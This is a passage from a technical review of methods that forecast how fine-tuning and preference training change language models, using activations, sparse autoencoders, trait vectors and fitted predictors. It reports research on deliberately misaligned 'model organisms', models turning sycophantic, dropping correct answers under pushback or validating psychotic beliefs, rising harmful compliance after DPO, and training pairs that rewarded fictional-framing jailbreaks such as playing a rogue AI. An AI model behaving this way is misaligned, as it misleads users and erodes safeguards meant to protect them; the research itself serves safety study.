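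Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to elicit them. The rate before fine-tuning was 40.75%. For secure and insecure code, the forecasts were 45.1% and 44.9%, and the actual rates were 47.9% and 45.4%. For two small sets of harmless instructions, one touching on safety topics, the forecasts were several points too high but in the right order. The average error over the four datasets was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

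For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the average vector raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did (47.3%). Part of the forecast rise may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Direction did matter for the other instructions, where adding the vector raised the rate to 52.1% and subtracting it left the rate roughly unchanged.

The method needs very little data. With four Reagan examples and α = 1 the forecast was 15.6%, and with 256 examples it was 16.6%. So few examples probably suffice only because they all came from the same Reagan-admiring source. Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary ones, but did not test this.

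### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues, whose R² of 20% to 50% appeared in the first section, make a narrower prediction. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each test question and had a language model rate each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The average rating for question i is yᵢ.

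For the predictor, they went back to the model as it was before this training, gave it only the question, and took the activation aᵢ from the last layer. They projected it onto 150 random directions dⱼ and squared the results:

xᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

This gives 150 numbers for each question. A Lasso regression then looks for weights bⱼ that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first term measures the errors, and the second penalizes large weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes a chance fit to 150 numbers less likely.

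The best result was an R² of 0.52 on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, for a model fine-tuned on financial advice. The typical error was 16.4 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 24.1 for guessing the average rating every time. The worst R² was 0.22, for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the questions 200 times, R² stayed slightly below zero, so the relationship is not due to chance. It is also stronger than the relationship between the ratings of the pre-trained model's answers and those of the fine-tuned model's, which correlated at about 0.3 on average, equivalent to an R² of about 0.09.

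But this method does not forecast a fine-tuning run, because Zhang and colleagues needed ratings of the finished model's answers to most of the questions to fit the weights. They also did not test whether weights from one run work for another. The activations of the purely pre-trained model predicted the ratings about as well as those of the chat model that they fine-tuned. This suggests that the predictor relies largely on what a question is about, which might also be clear from simply reading the question. A developer could still use such a predictor after a run by scoring a few hundred questions and then picking others to examine more closely.

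In a second experiment in the same paper, which does use the training data, Zhang and colleagues took the starting model's activations on the training prompts and found the 128 directions along which they vary most. For each test question, they calculated how much of its activation lies along these directions. If the overlap is large, the model represents the test question much as it represents the training prompts, and training might affect both in the same way.

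The results support this, at least in the middle of the network. There, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely a test question's change in activations resembled the changes on training prompts, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. At the last layer, the overlap explained 26%. Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt, instead of taking the last one, gave weak results at both layers.

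The overlap can't be used to distinguish a harmful dataset from a harmless one, because it doesn't depend on the responses. Two datasets with the same medical questions have the same overlap with any test question, even if one contains correct answers and the other dangerous ones. The overlap might forecast how far a change will spread, and someone could then read the data to find out what the change is.

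### Predicting which subjects will lose accuracy

Single entries of an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation z as a long list of features h, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activation from them:

h = f(Wₑz − b), ẑ = W_d h + b

The function f keeps only the strongest or only the positive entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes ẑ as close to z as possible. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as a type of mathematical argument.

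Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used these features to forecast how much fine-tuning on one subject will change a model's accuracy in others. Their method has two steps:

1. Run the starting model on questions from the training data, first alone and then after two solved examples from the same data. Select the 100 features that change the most.
2. Run it on questions from another subject, with and without five solved examples from that subject, and add up the squared changes in the same 100 features. The total is the transferability score.

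The first step assumes that seeing examples in the prompt changes a model in roughly the same way as training on them. This held fairly well for the SAE features of Qwen2.5-7B. Of the 100 features selected from the prompts, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning on mathematics. The SAE has 28,672 features, so a random selection of 100 would match fewer than one on average. The overlap was much smaller for the raw entries of the activation vectors.

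To test the score, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They then measured the change in accuracy on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The correlation between the score and the size of the change was 0.81 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.77 after fine-tuning on programming problems and 0.71 after fine-tuning on conversations about mental health. On the mathematics run, a simple comparison of activations between the training data and each subject gave a correlation of only 0.11.

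These correlations are probably too high because they include only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which nobody can identify before the run. Leaving out the middle cases makes any real relationship look stronger. If the changes were normally distributed, for example, keeping the top four and bottom four of 14 subjects would make a true correlation of 0.6 look like about 0.7.

Using one model's accuracy changes to predict another's is a simple baseline that does about as well as the score. Across all subjects for which the paper gives figures, the sizes of the changes in any two of the three models correlate at between 0.71 and 0.77, largely because accuracy in engineering fell furthest in all three, by 9 to 12 points. A developer who had already trained one model on the same data could therefore rank the subjects by expected change for the next model without an SAE. The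 score would still be useful for a dataset that nobody has trained on.

The score forecasts the size of a change but not its direction. That mattered little here because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. If a dataset helped some subjects and harmed others, the score would not show which subjects improved.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried the score on reinforcement learning (RL), and the correlation was low. They traced the failure to the first step. In RL the model learns from its own answers, and worked solutions placed in the prompt did not identify the features that changed. When they substituted the features that had actually changed, the correlation became strong again. The second step thus seems to carry over to RL, but a forecaster would first need a way to guess which features will change. An obvious thing to try is sampling answers from the starting model and using the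 highly rated ones as examples.

The assumption behind the first step may also fail for dispositions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared putting harmful medical advice in the prompt with training on it. Training Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 harmful answers lowered its rate of aligned answers to questions about its own self-interest by 12 percentage points, relative to a version trained on correct advice. Placing 100 such exchanges in the prompt, as if the model had written the answers, changed the rate by less than one point. The prompted model also gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it completed. The examples did affect the model, but differently from training, often making it reason until it ran out of tokens.

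### Trait directions in early pre-training

Forecasts of dispositions often rely on a trait direction. To find one, researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text should strengthen the trait. A forecast made with v before fine-tuning is useful only if v still has the same effect in the fine-tuned model.

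*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that a persona vector can persist through far more training than a fine-tuning run involves. The researchers used 17 copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pre-training. Early copies cannot follow instructions, so the researchers described a malicious or harmless character named Alex and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. A second language model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended trait. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humor.

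Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pre-training, except for humor, which had barely emerged by the end. Directions may exist even earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The early directions still strengthened the traits when added to the finished chat model, though directions from later checkpoints usually had a larger effect.

The directions changed during pre-training. The earliest and final directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73 degrees). That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but a direction could still have picked up other meanings. The malicious continuations also changed, with more of them involving harm done for pleasure as pre-training went on.

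A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results, but its directions for malice from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished chat model. In OLMo, preference training weakened the effect of the directions for malice and sycophancy the most, so steering with the same strength can change behavior by a different amount after each stage. A forecaster should probably recompute trait directions for each starting model, though the stability in OLMo suggests that they will stay meaningful during one more fine-tuning run.

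### What a trait reading responds to

These experiments show that adding a trait direction changes behavior. A forecast uses the direction the other way round. It measures how far activations move along v and infers a change in the trait from that. The reading for a movement Δ is

v · Δ / ‖v‖

Kaplan's experiments show why this inference can fail. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%, and took readings for seven traits using another team's published code. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading, and including harmful answers moved it further by about half that amount. Yet the model trained only on correct advice showed no more self-interest than the original.

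A toy example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for power-seeking and one for the style of medical advice. The researchers' example responses differed in both, so their "power-seeking" direction might be (0.8, 0.6). Training on correct advice moves the style coordinate by 10, which raises the reading along this direction by 6 even though power-seeking has not changed. If the advice is harmful, training also moves the power-seeking coordinate by 3.75, which adds only 3 to the reading. Adding the direction to the activations would still make the model more power-seeking.

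However, training on correct advice made Qwen refuse 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests when it answered without reasoning first, and made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 points fewer. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they suggest that the readings may partly reflect a real weakening of the models' safety training, not just a change of style.

The readings were much more informative when Kaplan used the version trained on correct advice as the baseline. In the table, 100% is the reading for the fully harmful dataset, and the other two rows show how much less often Qwen gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest.

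| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

The behavior follows the reading closely when the model answers without reasoning, but with reasoning, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looks the same as the one trained on correct advice. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to remove most of the difference at 75%, and even meaningless filler seemed to remove some of it. The training examples contained no reasoning, which may be why they changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reaching a harmful answer in its reasoning and then hiding it.

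Kaplan took these readings from models that had already finished training, so they are not forecasts, but they do affect how researchers should build and score forecasts. A trait forecast needs a matched harmless dataset for comparison, and it has to state whether the finished model will reason before it answers. Otherwise, an accurate forecast of the weight change could look like a false alarm.

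Random variation between runs also limits how precise the readings can be. Two runs on the same fully harmful data with different random seeds gave power-seeking readings that differed by 16% of the full shift, and the gap exceeded 20% for some other traits. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars that cover only the choice of prompts are much too narrow.

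The behavioral tests also limit which forecasts can be checked, because they can miss small changes. Kaplan's 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, could reliably detect changes as small as about 3 points when Qwen reasoned, but the change had to be at least about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. A study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

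### Why narrow datasets may make forecasting look easy

Most of these experiments used training data on a single subject or with a single hidden bias. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such data leaves unusually obvious traces in a model's activations. They examined 33 "model organisms", models deliberately given an unusual trait for study. Some were trained to treat false facts about baking as true, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

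Researchers fed ordinary web text to each fine-tuned model and its original version, and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. When they converted this difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text much like its training data. A GPT-5 agent given this information and allowed five questions to the models worked out at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the information, an agent did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

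Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favoring text about baking, whatever the prompt. To check, they removed the constant difference from the activations of three fine-tuned models. All three became worse at predicting the training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

The method of Wang and colleagues imitates a constant shift of this kind by adding the same vector to every answer. It should therefore work best on narrow data, and most of its tests used such data. The main exception was the set of harmless instructions without safety topics, for which the forecast was 7 points too high. More varied training leaves much weaker traces. In the experiments on false facts, adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact reduced the traces considerably. With equal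 amounts of both, the agent could no longer identify the purpose of the training. The models sometimes learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, which may explain part of the reduction. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for weaker learning by matching how strongly the models showed their traits. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they used seven training recipes and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often. The results from four tools for reading activations still varied widely with the recipe, the quirk and the base model.

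The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers worked them into the data for OLMo's normal preference training, which is closest to how an unwanted trait might arise in a real product. They were generally harder still to find in another 96 models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. These tools are used on finished models, so the results don't directly measure how accurate a forecast made before training would be. But they show that the same change in behavior can leave very different traces in the activations. None of the forecasts above was tested on models trained in different ways to show the same behavior, and a forecast that relies on one kind of trace could easily fail such a test.

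## Forecasts for preference training on the open Olmo data

Most of the forecasts in the previous section were for narrow datasets, many of them built to produce a known effect. Preference training for a real assistant uses hundreds of thousands of response pairs on many subjects, and its developers don't know beforehand which side effects to look for. Outside researchers can rarely study such a run because most companies keep their data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data for its OLMo 3 family of models.

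### What the institute released

Olmo's training data, training recipe, and intermediate checkpoints are public, as is a suite of capability tests called OLMES (Ai2, 2026). A forecaster can take the model from before preference training, use the real preference data to predict how it will change, and compare that prediction with the trained model. Researchers can also change one part of the training run and repeat it.

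The preference data, part of a collection called Dolci, consist of 259,922 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes where they came from. For about 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The other 10,000 are conversations with several turns. The labels therefore reflect which model wrote a response or which response GPT-4.1 chose, and the trained model can pick up any habit that correlates with either.

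### How the concept test works

Bhalla and colleagues used Dolci to forecast what DPO would change. Because the best policy is an exponential tilt of the starting model, they reason that DPO should strengthen the concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which they first fine-tuned on Dolci's supervised examples, and they trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model. The main version of their method has five steps:

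1. Run the starting model on both responses in each pair, and record the share of tokens on which each SAE feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 groups, which serve as concepts. One of them covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the concepts that appear in either response.
4. Score each pair on each concept. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score is the average over the concept's features.
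5. For each topic and concept, subtract the average score in all other topics from the average score in this one. The result is Δ.

Suppose a concept has ten features, and in one pair four of them pass the threshold only in the preferred response and one passes only in the rejected response. The pair's score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If the average score is 0.12 for pairs in the topic and 0.02 for other pairs, Δ is 0.10, and DPO should strengthen the concept in that topic.

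Step 3 ignores which response was preferred, because otherwise the topics would already contain the difference that step 5 tests for. The subtraction in step 5 removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses may be longer, which could push more features over the threshold regardless of topic.

With 416,768 combinations of topic and concept, some will have a large Δ by chance. The researchers therefore compute Δ on two halves of the data and keep only combinations with the same sign in both. This filter is weak, because pure noise would pass it half the time. They also rank the combinations by the smaller of the two values, which helps more. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, warns in the notes to a public viewer for the results that the test statistics are useful for ranking but should not be read as literal p-values.

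A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It groups the SAE features that appear in prompts, finds the prompts that express each group most strongly, and checks whether the preferred and rejected responses to those prompts differ in an unusual way. This can separate cases that an overall average would mix together. For example, if preferred responses contain more refusals, a developer needs to know whether they refuse dangerous requests or harmless requests for advice.

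### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts by having the models from before and after DPO answer Dolci prompts, then running the SAE on the answers. They compared the predicted change in each concept with the actual change. R² was 0.9 for the main version and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. They had expected the second to do worse because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

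The 0.9 is for predicting the activity of SAE features in the model's answers, and no judge rated the behavior. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announced the work in June 2026, is therefore too broad in presenting it as accuracy in predicting which behaviors DPO will strengthen or weaken. The prompts also came from the training dataset, so the test doesn't show whether a change spreads to other kinds of prompt. On these prompts, one would expect DPO to make the answers more like the preferred responses, and the result is good evidence that the SAE captures much of that change.

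The 0.9 also comes from comparing concepts within one training run, so it doesn't measure how well the method would tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one. The paper describes it as a correlation, which suggests that it is r², with r about 0.95. If so, it doesn't test whether the predicted sizes were right.

Goodfire argues that the method should beat two simpler ones. It says that text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarize a text's meaning) combine every aspect of a response, and that using a language model to read the data produces only a guess about what training will do. Both arguments are plausible, but neither the announcement nor the paper reports a comparison. An even simpler baseline would count things like bold text, links and refusals in the two sets of responses. It might do well, because formatting and standard refusal phrases were among the most prominent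 concepts in the main version.

### The behaviors it found

The main version flagged pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. Bhalla and colleagues then tested four models before and after DPO. The 70B model used the preference data from Tülu 3, and the others used Dolci.

| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after | Capability score, before → after |
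|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 89% → 99% | 40% → 43% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 90% → 98% | 54% → 63% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90% → 100% | 59% → 70% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88% → 98% | 51% → 62% |

All four models gave more harmful responses after DPO, though the rise was small for OLMo 3 7B. They also answered more harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general.

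The version that starts from prompts led to some much narrower findings. The researchers tested four of them on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts each:

- When asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave 37 links that did not work before DPO and 412 afterwards.
- In reply to physics questions full of nonsense equations, its praise for the user rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale.
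- It could name a benchmark from a description 8% of the time before DPO and 25% afterwards.
- It wrote more willingly in a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

A developer probably wouldn't have thought to test for the last of these. The praise for bad physics would also have been easy to miss, because the average score on 15 standard sycophancy tests barely changed.

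For a developer, these findings are in some ways more useful than the R² of 0.9, since they concern behavior that people can count or judge. But the researchers selected them as some of the most interesting cases and do not report how many other high-ranking predictions they checked or how many failed. A developer who gets several hundred warnings needs to know what share will come true. Researchers could estimate this by recording the top 50 predictions and 50 random ones before training, then testing them all.

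### Tracing a known problem

Developers already knew to test for a rise in harmful responses. Ai2 says the researchers traced part of the rise to individual Dolci pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. According to Goodfire, in many of these pairs the user justified the request with a fictional setting. In one, the user asked the model to play a rogue AI in a lawless world and find a drug dealer there.

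Tracing a behavior to its training data is easier than forecasting it because researchers already know which behavior to look for. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) gives an example from OLMo 3 7B, which began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. An attribution method scored every training pair by its likely influence on this behavior. The top pair favored compliance, which seems to explain the change, but the bottom pair favored refusal. Some pair always ranks highest, and finding it doesn't explain why the pairs favoring the opposite behavior didn't outweigh it. A forecast has to account for the pairs on both sides. Editing the suspect pairs and training again is a stronger test, and the section on retraining covers the results.

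### Projecting the data onto values

The main subject of *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* is a different forecast for the same kind of training. It concerns values, meaning general considerations that influence how a model answers subjective questions, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. The researchers used a test with 43,960 prompts, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A language model rates how strongly an answer favors each value, and the one with the higher rating wins. A Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many sports rankings, then finds a score s for each value such that

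P(value i beats value j) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)]

A value that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of the time.

In OLMo 3 7B, the scores changed most during the second round of supervised fine-tuning and during DPO, and changed little during RL. Supervised fine-tuning raised the values related to safety and DPO then lowered them, which agrees with the results above.

To forecast the change from DPO, the researchers subtract the starting model's activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred response. This gives a difference dᵢ for each of the n pairs. They also compute a direction vₖ for each value from example responses in the values test. The predicted shift is the average projection:

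pₖ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ · vₖ

As with Kaplan's trait readings, a positive pₖ does not by itself mean that the value will rise, so the researchers compared the ranking of the 265 predictions with that of the actual changes. For supervised fine-tuning, dᵢ is the difference between the response in the dataset and the one the starting model would have written. The researchers also tried using gradients or text embeddings instead of activations. Text embeddings don't involve the starting model.

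Across various fine-tuned OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, most of the rank correlations were positive. Activations gave the most consistent results, doing better than embeddings for DPO but worse for supervised fine-tuning. Embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on it lowered some safety-related values, even though the prompts were ordinary programming requests. Activations predicted these changes moderately well, which supports measuring the starting model, but this is only one dataset. Using 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as using all of it.

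Refusals make these correlations hard to interpret. For many values, the example answers that favor the value most strongly are refusals, so a model that starts to refuse more often will score higher on all of these values. If a run mainly changes how often the model refuses, a forecaster who correctly predicts whether refusals will rise or fall will put most of the 265 values in roughly the right order. Each run may therefore provide little more than one independent test.

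The researchers rewrote the values test to contain no refusals, but the values that had been tied to refusal still tended to move together. The researchers' forecasts sometimes matched the actual changes better than a ranking of values by refusal alone, so the forecasts probably contain some information beyond refusal. The researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive".

Two of their experiments show what forecasts miss when they are based on the difference between preferred and rejected responses. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so safety was forecast to rise. It fell, because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what OLMo would have written itself. In the other experiment, the researchers trained on about 16,000 of OLMo's preference pairs and then on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Swapping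 the labels reverses the sign of every prediction but not its size. However, the swapped labels, which favored safer answers, changed the model more than the original ones did, apparently because it was easier to reinforce OLMo's existing safety training than to undo it.

### Why one result looks so much stronger

The R² of 0.9 comes from a much easier test than the inconclusive results on values. Bhalla and colleagues used the same SAE and the same kind of prompts to make the forecast and to measure the outcome. The value forecasts were checked against a separate language model's judgments of answers to separate prompts.

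The concepts were also more specific than the values. There were hundreds of them, and many correspond to something visible in the text, such as a link or a religious subject. Values are more abstract and overlap, so there is less detail to predict. Finally, the values study included baselines that showed how much embeddings or refusal alone could explain. The concept test might have looked less impressive next to similar baselines.

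Neither team tested its method on the outcome the other team predicted, so the results don't show that concept tests are better than projections. A fair comparison would use both methods to forecast the same judged behaviors on prompts outside the training data.

### Changes that no training example shows

Both methods look for a difference in the data that resembles the change in behavior. Blank and colleagues found a change in OLMo 3 7B that has no obvious example in the data. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object to its answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer to please the user in any of them.

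The change seems to come from the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If model C writes all the preferred responses and model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)], where p is the probability each model assigns to response y. DPO therefore rewards responses that C is more likely to write than R. For sycophancy, the researchers approximate this reward by log(s_C/s_R), where s is how often each model gives in.

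In 15 DPO runs on responses from different pairs of models, the log-ratio predicted how often the trained model gave in, with an R² of 0.76. A model trained on the Qwen pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels lowered that rate to 0.6%.

This R² is lower than 0.9, but it measures something closer to what a developer needs, because the cases are whole training runs with different data. The forecast also takes little compute, since it requires testing only the two models that write the responses. But the researchers fitted the line to the same 15 runs, all of which began from the same starting model. Two further datasets, the half of Dolci that GPT-4.1 judged and Dolci as a whole, also followed the pattern. Larger models tended to give in more, so the ratio of the two models' sizes might predict nearly as well and would be a good baseline.

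These findings seem to conflict with the flat sycophancy scores that Bhalla and colleagues reported. Different tests may explain this, since Bhalla and colleagues averaged scores over 15 tasks, only one of which asks the model whether it is sure of its answer. They also focused on Llama, while Blank and colleagues tested OLMo.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a similar effect on product recommendations. Most language models name Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but tend to choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. Across 26 product categories where the well-known and recommended brands differ in this way, DPO raised OLMo 3 7B's probability of picking the recommended brand over the well-known one by 24 percentage points. The increase was 16 points for OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 for Tülu 3 8B. Yet a search of OLMo's preference data for advice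 requests in these categories found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the recommended brand first. When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of measuring probabilities, the change appeared during RL, so its timing is less certain for that model.

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judged the responses. Tülu 3 allows a rough test because GPT-4o rated all of its pairs. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from Tülu's original favorite, DPO moved Tülu's choice 8 points toward GPT-4o's (90% interval: 2 to 14).

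A forecaster should therefore test the models that wrote and judged the data as well as the starting model. This may matter less when the starting model writes both responses in each pair, because the log-ratio is then zero and only the judge's preferences and chance differences between the responses remain.

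## Statistical predictors fitted to hundreds of runs

The activation forecasts in the last two sections mostly use formulas that researchers chose in advance. Other researchers have followed the QSAR approach and fitted formulas to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Most of their work predicts scores on exams and similar tasks, not dispositions, but it covers far more runs than the activation studies, so it shows more clearly where a fitted forecast can go wrong.

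### Exam scores from a 100-step trial

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected results from more than 1,300 LoRA runs on one starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The outcome was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, averaged over three random seeds. They made many training sets from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly by sampling 500 to 25,000 examples, keeping only certain subjects, or corrupting up to 20% of the labels. They also varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step).

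They describe each candidate run with 14 features of the dataset and ten features of a trial run that lasts 100 steps:

| Source | Group | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Size and form | Number of examples; their length; ratio of response length to prompt length; share of code and special characters |
| Dataset | Variety | Share of near-duplicates; share of distinct words; repeated phrases; variety of meaning among responses; share of outliers |
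| Dataset | Difficulty | Grammatical complexity of prompts; similarity of prompt and response; overlap in their wording; distance from the vocabulary of pre-training text; perplexity |
| Trial | Loss | Starting value; speed of decline; variability |
| Trial | Gradients | Size; agreement between successive steps; share of entries near zero |
| Trial | Changed model | Distance the weights moved; sensitivity of the loss to small random changes in the weights; accuracy lost on an unrelated task; share of inactive units |

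Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when a model predicts a text well. It is the only dataset feature that requires running the starting model.

The predictor is LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Luo and colleagues began with more than 50 candidate features and chose these 24 without looking at the test runs, which avoids the mistake in Kubinyi's first experiment. The table compares the predictor's results with those of simpler methods. Early-stop extrapolation extends the trial's loss curve in a straight line, and ProxyLM predicts the score from the scores of much smaller models.

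| Method | Typical error (points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stop extrapolation | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Perplexity of the data | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| All dataset features | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| All trial features | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Speed at which the trial's loss falls | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead (all 24 features) | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The published R² values imply that always guessing the average score would give an error of about 17 points, so even the weakest method does better than that. The speed at which the loss falls was, by itself, a slightly better predictor than all ten trial features together. The large gain came from combining the trial features with the dataset features.

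Luo and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which runs to complete. With a passing score of 55% on the exam, they would have completed 36.1% of the runs, kept 94.5% of the successful ones, and saved 58.4% of the compute. The saving is the share of runs skipped minus about 5% for the trials, and it was large because 62% of the candidates fell short of the threshold. If nine in ten candidates had reached it, even a perfect forecast would have saved only about 5%. Screening was less reliable at a threshold of 70%, which only 2.9% of runs reached. By the published figures, fewer than a third of the runs selected at that threshold would have succeeded.

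### What the test runs had in common with the training runs

Luo and colleagues chose the test runs at random, so two samples of Alpaca could fall on opposite sides of the split, and perhaps even the same sample with two different batch sizes. Drug chemists would expect such a split to make the predictor look more accurate than it is. A fairer test would hold out every variant of one source, such as Dolly. The paper doesn't include two useful controls, one that copies the score of the most similar earlier run and another that uses only what the researchers already knew about each run, such as how many labels they had corrupted.

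The outcomes were also unusually easy to tell apart. More than half of the test runs ended below 50% on an exam where guessing gives 25%. Forecasting therefore requires identifying badly damaged models, and one feature from the trial run directly measures damage on an unrelated task. For small datasets, the trial may also cover much of the training, since 100 steps at a batch size of 32 amount to about six passes through 500 examples. An error of 1.47 points would be less impressive in a developer's usual case, where the results from candidate datasets might differ by only two or three points.

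A study of one starting model can't show how the choice of model affects the result. Luo and colleagues repeated the study with about 400 runs on Llama 3 8B and 450 on the smaller Qwen2-0.5B, fitting a new predictor for each. The errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, compared with 6.76 and 4.00 for ProxyLM. These results suggest that the same features are useful for other models, but they don't show that a predictor fitted to one model works on another. Luo and colleagues say that a substantially different model may need new runs for calibration.

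### How much of the outcome is chance

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how accurate any such forecast could be. Let R be the final score of a run, which varies with the random seed. Let I_c be everything the forecaster knows after a trial of c steps, and I_∞ the complete record of the run. The lowest possible mean squared error is

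L(c) = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I_∞)]

The left term is the intrinsic limit, the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run, and the right term is the optimization variance, which a longer trial can reduce.

Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. No forecast made before training can then have a typical error below 2 points. If 1 of the 4 comes from randomness in the exam itself and a trial explains two-thirds of the other 3, the remaining variance is 2 and the limit falls to √2, about 1.4 points.

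TuneAhead's error is measured against an average over three seeds, but most developers would carry out only a single run, for which the error would be larger. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, an error of 1.47 on three-run averages would correspond to about 2.2 on a single run.

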